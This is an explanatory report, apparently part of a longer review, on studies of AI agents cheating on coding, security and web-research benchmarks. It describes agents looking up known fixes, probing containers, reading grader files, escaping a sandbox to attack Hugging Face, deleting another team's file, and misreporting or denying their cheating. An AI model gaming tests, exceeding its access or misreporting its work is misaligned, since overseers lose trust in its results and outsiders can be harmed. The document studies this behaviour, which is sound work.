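Lookups were far more common in a later study at Cursor. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports on 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. A second language model read each trajectory, without knowing whether the attempt had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The agent had done so in 63% of its successes. Across all attempts, it found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the repository's history in 9%.

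Jain then ran the same test in a sealed environment, which reduced the repository's history to a single commit until scoring and allowed network access only to approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

These figures suggest that Opus 4.8 often looked up fixes it didn't need. If 63% of its successes were lookups, it solved about 55% of all tasks by looking up the fix and another 32% without doing so. If it couldn't have solved any of the looked-up tasks itself, its sealed score would have been about 32%. The actual score was 41 points higher, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of the looked-up tasks without the fix.

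The drop of 14.1 points only roughly measures how much the lookups raised scores. Sealing the environment also removed legitimate help, such as online documentation and the repository's earlier history, though that loss probably mattered little, at least for Opus 4.6, whose score hardly changed. Some of the drop may come from faulty tasks that test for something the instructions never mention, since an agent can hardly pass such a test without seeing the fix. But the approved registries may still have held later releases that contained fixes, in which case the drop understates the effect of the lookups.

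The table shows some of the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test with several programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Standard | Sealed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
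| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Sealing the environment moved Composer 2.5 from ahead of both GPT models and Opus 4.6 to behind all three. It also removed more than half of Opus 4.8's apparent improvement over Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, cutting its lead from 14.8 points to 6.0.

Cursor has an interest in casting doubt on public benchmarks, because its coding tool competes with those of other AI companies and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own benchmark. But Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes it less likely that the study was designed to flatter its product.

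### Searching where there is nothing to find

The sealed scores do not show whether agents kept looking for the fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested this with 20 tasks from three large open-source projects. These were the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Nine models attempted each task three times. The container had no network access, and Gui had removed all later commits, including leftovers in Git's internal storage. The agents could read the code but not change it, and had to propose a fix.

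Gui sorted the agents' searches by how far they departed from ordinary work. The mildest was looking for later commits in the repository's branches or online. A more serious kind was searching Git's internal storage for commits that no branch leads to. The most serious was searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the container. Gui did not count listing the repository's whole history or remembering the fix from training.

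Nearly every model searched. In one FFmpeg task the software failed to build, and Gui accepts that checking the installed packages was a normal part of the work. The following counts show on how many of the other nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks each model searched at least once.

| Model | Tasks with a search, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 |
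| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

Some agents wrote down why they were searching for an existing fix. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working on a timing bug in Linux, reasoned that benchmark designers often copy a repository at its starting commit and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copy. It searched the repository's history and internal storage, the network and the rest of the disk, found nothing, and settled on its own plan. GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that FFmpeg's developers had since fixed the bug it was assigned. It tried to download the current code, failed, and worked out a fix from the code it had.

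Without such a statement, it can be hard to tell what a search was for. Gui's most serious category includes listing the libraries installed on the machine, which a programmer might do to see what the code can use. Gui excuses this check only in the task about the failed build, so the counts in the table may include some ordinary work.

Gui also reports that models searched more on harder tasks. Gui measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varied between repeated attempts, reasoning that it varies little when models always solve or always fail the task. Seven of the eight models other than Claude searched on the LLVM task with the largest variation, while no model searched on either of two tasks with some of the smallest. But one of those two tasks required correcting an email address in a copyright notice, and the other required a label for an image format, so the agents may have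 had no reason to look anything up.

Difficulty does not explain every lookup, since Opus 4.8 apparently retrieved many fixes in Cursor's test for bugs it could have repaired itself. An agent that can get the answer with one web request may do so before trying anything else. In Gui's container, however, every search failed, so only a stuck agent had much reason to keep searching.

### A learned habit or resourceful searching

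Gui argues that the models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answer, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. Some evidence supports this. Models from different companies used similar sequences of commands, and some of their reasoning referred to how benchmark designers prepare repositories. The training runs in the previous section also show that rewards can make lookups more common. Thaman compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks, and the one trained with reinforcement learning exploited them substantially more often.

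Gui did not examine any model's training data. Xiaomi published a task collection that contained leaked fixes, which could be a source of its models' behavior, but it isn't clear whether MiMo V2.6 Flash trained on those tasks. Thaman's comparison shows an effect of reinforcement learning in general and does not separate leaky training environments from sealed ones.

The models may instead just be resourceful. A programmer stuck on a bug in Linux might well check whether a newer version has fixed it, and language models have read a lot of text by programmers who do this. Nothing in Gui's description of the instructions prohibits it. If this explanation is right, a model trained only in sealed environments would search too. In a study mentioned by NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models coding tests that no honest solution could pass, and more capable models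 generally cheated more. That fits the idea of resourcefulness, but it also fits Gui's explanation, because more capable models have often had more reinforcement learning.

Opus 4.8 is hard to explain with a simple version of either account. It is very capable and often retrieved fixes in Cursor's test, yet it did not search in Gui's. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with the leaks and one without, and then give both tasks that leak nothing. If the copy trained with leaks searched more, the leaks would be the cause.

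Both explanations could be partly right. An agent could first look for the answer out of ordinary resourcefulness, and training in which the answer was available could then turn the search into a habit. Removing the answer afterwards would not necessarily undo that habit. A fruitless search takes only a few commands, and an agent that then solves the task honestly still earns the full reward, so training that rewards only the result would do little to discourage searching.

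### Why Opus 4.8 behaved differently in the two tests

Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported with earlier ones. In 60 attempts, Opus 4.8 searched only to check packages in the build task. If its true rate of other searches on these tasks were 5%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 60 independent attempts, so the rate was probably low. But Cursor's results for the same model show that the rate is not low everywhere.

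Network access is the most obvious difference. Most of the lookups in Cursor's test went through the public web, and only 9% of attempts used the repository's history. Cursor's copies of the benchmark also predated a repair that removed later commits from the history. In Gui's container, neither the web nor the history could supply the answer. The difference in access can't be the whole explanation, because the other models tried the network anyway and Opus 4.8 did not.

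The agents' instructions may also have mattered. Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when the researchers told the model to keep working without stopping. Gui's agents were in a read-only planning mode, so they could not run tests or edit code. An agent that only has to propose a plan has less reason to look for code that is certain to pass than one that has to submit a working fix.

Effort is another possible cause. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8's standard and sealed scores differed by 3.8 to 5.2 points at the three lower effort settings, and by 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. Jain audited attempts made at the highest setting, and Gui does not report the setting.

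Finally, the tasks may have looked different to the model. Cursor used a well-known public benchmark, while Gui's tasks came from a private collection. In one attempt Jain describes, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug using a program already installed in its container. The installed version was newer than the fix and worked correctly, so the agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. Clues like this can prompt a search even if the fix is out of reach. Finding out which of these differences mattered would require changing them one at a time.

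### Telling agents not to cheat

Forbidding lookups is easier than sealing an environment, and it is the only option when an agent needs open access to do its work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Each model attempted each task once under each set, for a total of 1,518 attempts, and Kouremetis audited every one.

The first set contained no rule against cheating. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Without the cheated passes the average was 26.1%, and some models' scores had been up to five times too high. Only one model never cheated. The others looked for published solutions online, read answer files belonging to the test's infrastructure, and examined information about the container.

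Kouremetis contrasts this with CAISI's earlier audit, which found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench records. The closest equivalent here is the share of all attempts that ended in a cheated pass, about 15%. The newer models may account for only part of the increase, because the tasks and auditing also differed.

The second set of instructions told agents to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The third listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the first set to 8.5% under the strictest. (The 33.0% is a separate measure from the 37.1%, which is a share of passes.) Eight models still got some of their passes by cheating.

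The extra rule in BaitBench had a much smaller effect, probably in part because agents can recognize when they are searching for a published solution more easily than when their data analysis relies on a shortcut.

Under the strict instructions, the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Agents in the previous section similarly found new routes when designers closed the old ones. Kouremetis also reports that four models cheated more under the strict instructions. Each model made only 23 attempts under each set of instructions, so one extra case raises its cheating rate by more than 4 percentage points, and some of these increases may be due to chance.

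Gui cites similar findings for coding agents from two other audits, *Shortcutting the Fix* by Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) and a report by the testing company Vals AI. Several open models tried shortcuts in most of their attempts. Disconnecting the network did not stop them from trying, but naming the forbidden routes in the instructions made them try less often.

Instructions can name only the loopholes their writer knows about. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests what happens when they miss one. It plants loopholes in the tasks of Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of coding and command-line problems, so that a program can detect when an agent exploits one. The instructions vary in how much they reveal about the loophole, so researchers can check whether a general warning also prevents exploits its writer did not foresee.

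### Security and web-research tests

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not reliable either. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). This agrees with the hint experiments described earlier, in which models often did not mention what had influenced their answers.

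Security tests are also difficult to seal, because they ask agents to break into systems and give them the tools to do it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. This was an attempt to tamper with the score rather than look up an answer, but it shows that an environment designed to be sealed may not be, and that an agent's search for a shortcut can harm people unconnected to the test.

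Some cheating on security tests requires no information about the answer, so hiding every published solution would not prevent it. In one of CAISI's tests, agents had to take a server offline by exploiting a particular flaw in its software. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. The agent passed because the scorer checked only whether the server was down.

Designers of web-research tests can't cut off the internet, because the task is to use it. The questions in OpenAI's BrowseComp have answers that are hard to find online. In *What I learned from cheating clankers*, a podcast episode about recent cases of cheating, Wilson (2026) refers listeners to Anthropic's investigation of how Claude Opus 4.6 recovered BrowseComp answers. The investigation covered contamination and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is taking a test. An agent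 that recognises the test can search for its answers instead of researching the question.

Designers can block sites known to hold answers. NIST describes how the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers and blocked Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored. The models' performance fell by about 15%. Blocking known sites still leaves open any site the designers have not thought of, as with registries and web archives in the coding tests.

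### The newest models

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported on 6 December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched early that month. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. For some of these, the table shows the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

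| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates, while four models with downloadable weights had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. In at least two cases, newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 had a lower rate than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, had much lower rates than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

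According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. With so few runs, a few incidents can noticeably change a model's rate. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The test can therefore distinguish a model at 4% from one at 50%, but small differences near the top of the table mean little.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than looking up an answer. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A low rate on such tasks is good evidence of restraint in those situations, but it does not show how often the model would retrieve a published fix. Gray Swan's 4.1%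 for Opus 5.5 and the 63% for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's study measure different things, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are reasons for other groups to repeat the tests, though they don't show that the results are wrong. Gray Swan keeps its test items out of training data by keeping them private, which protects against memorisation but makes it harder for outsiders to check the scenarios.

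A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice began the instructions with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

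On a larger set of such tasks, which is still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Both models had the same rate, 4.1%, in Gray Swan's test, which shows how much these figures depend on the choice of tasks. Automatic graders had flagged some of Fable 5.2's attempts, and peralice at first took these for false alarms because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers its programs used.

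Fable 5.2 also exploited unplanned flaws in a Terminal-Bench task. From this and other comparisons, peralice suspects that the model exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that it has improved mainly on tasks with a recognisable trap. The experiments took only a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, tests with planted shortcuts will increasingly underestimate how often the newest models use shortcuts that task designers overlooked.
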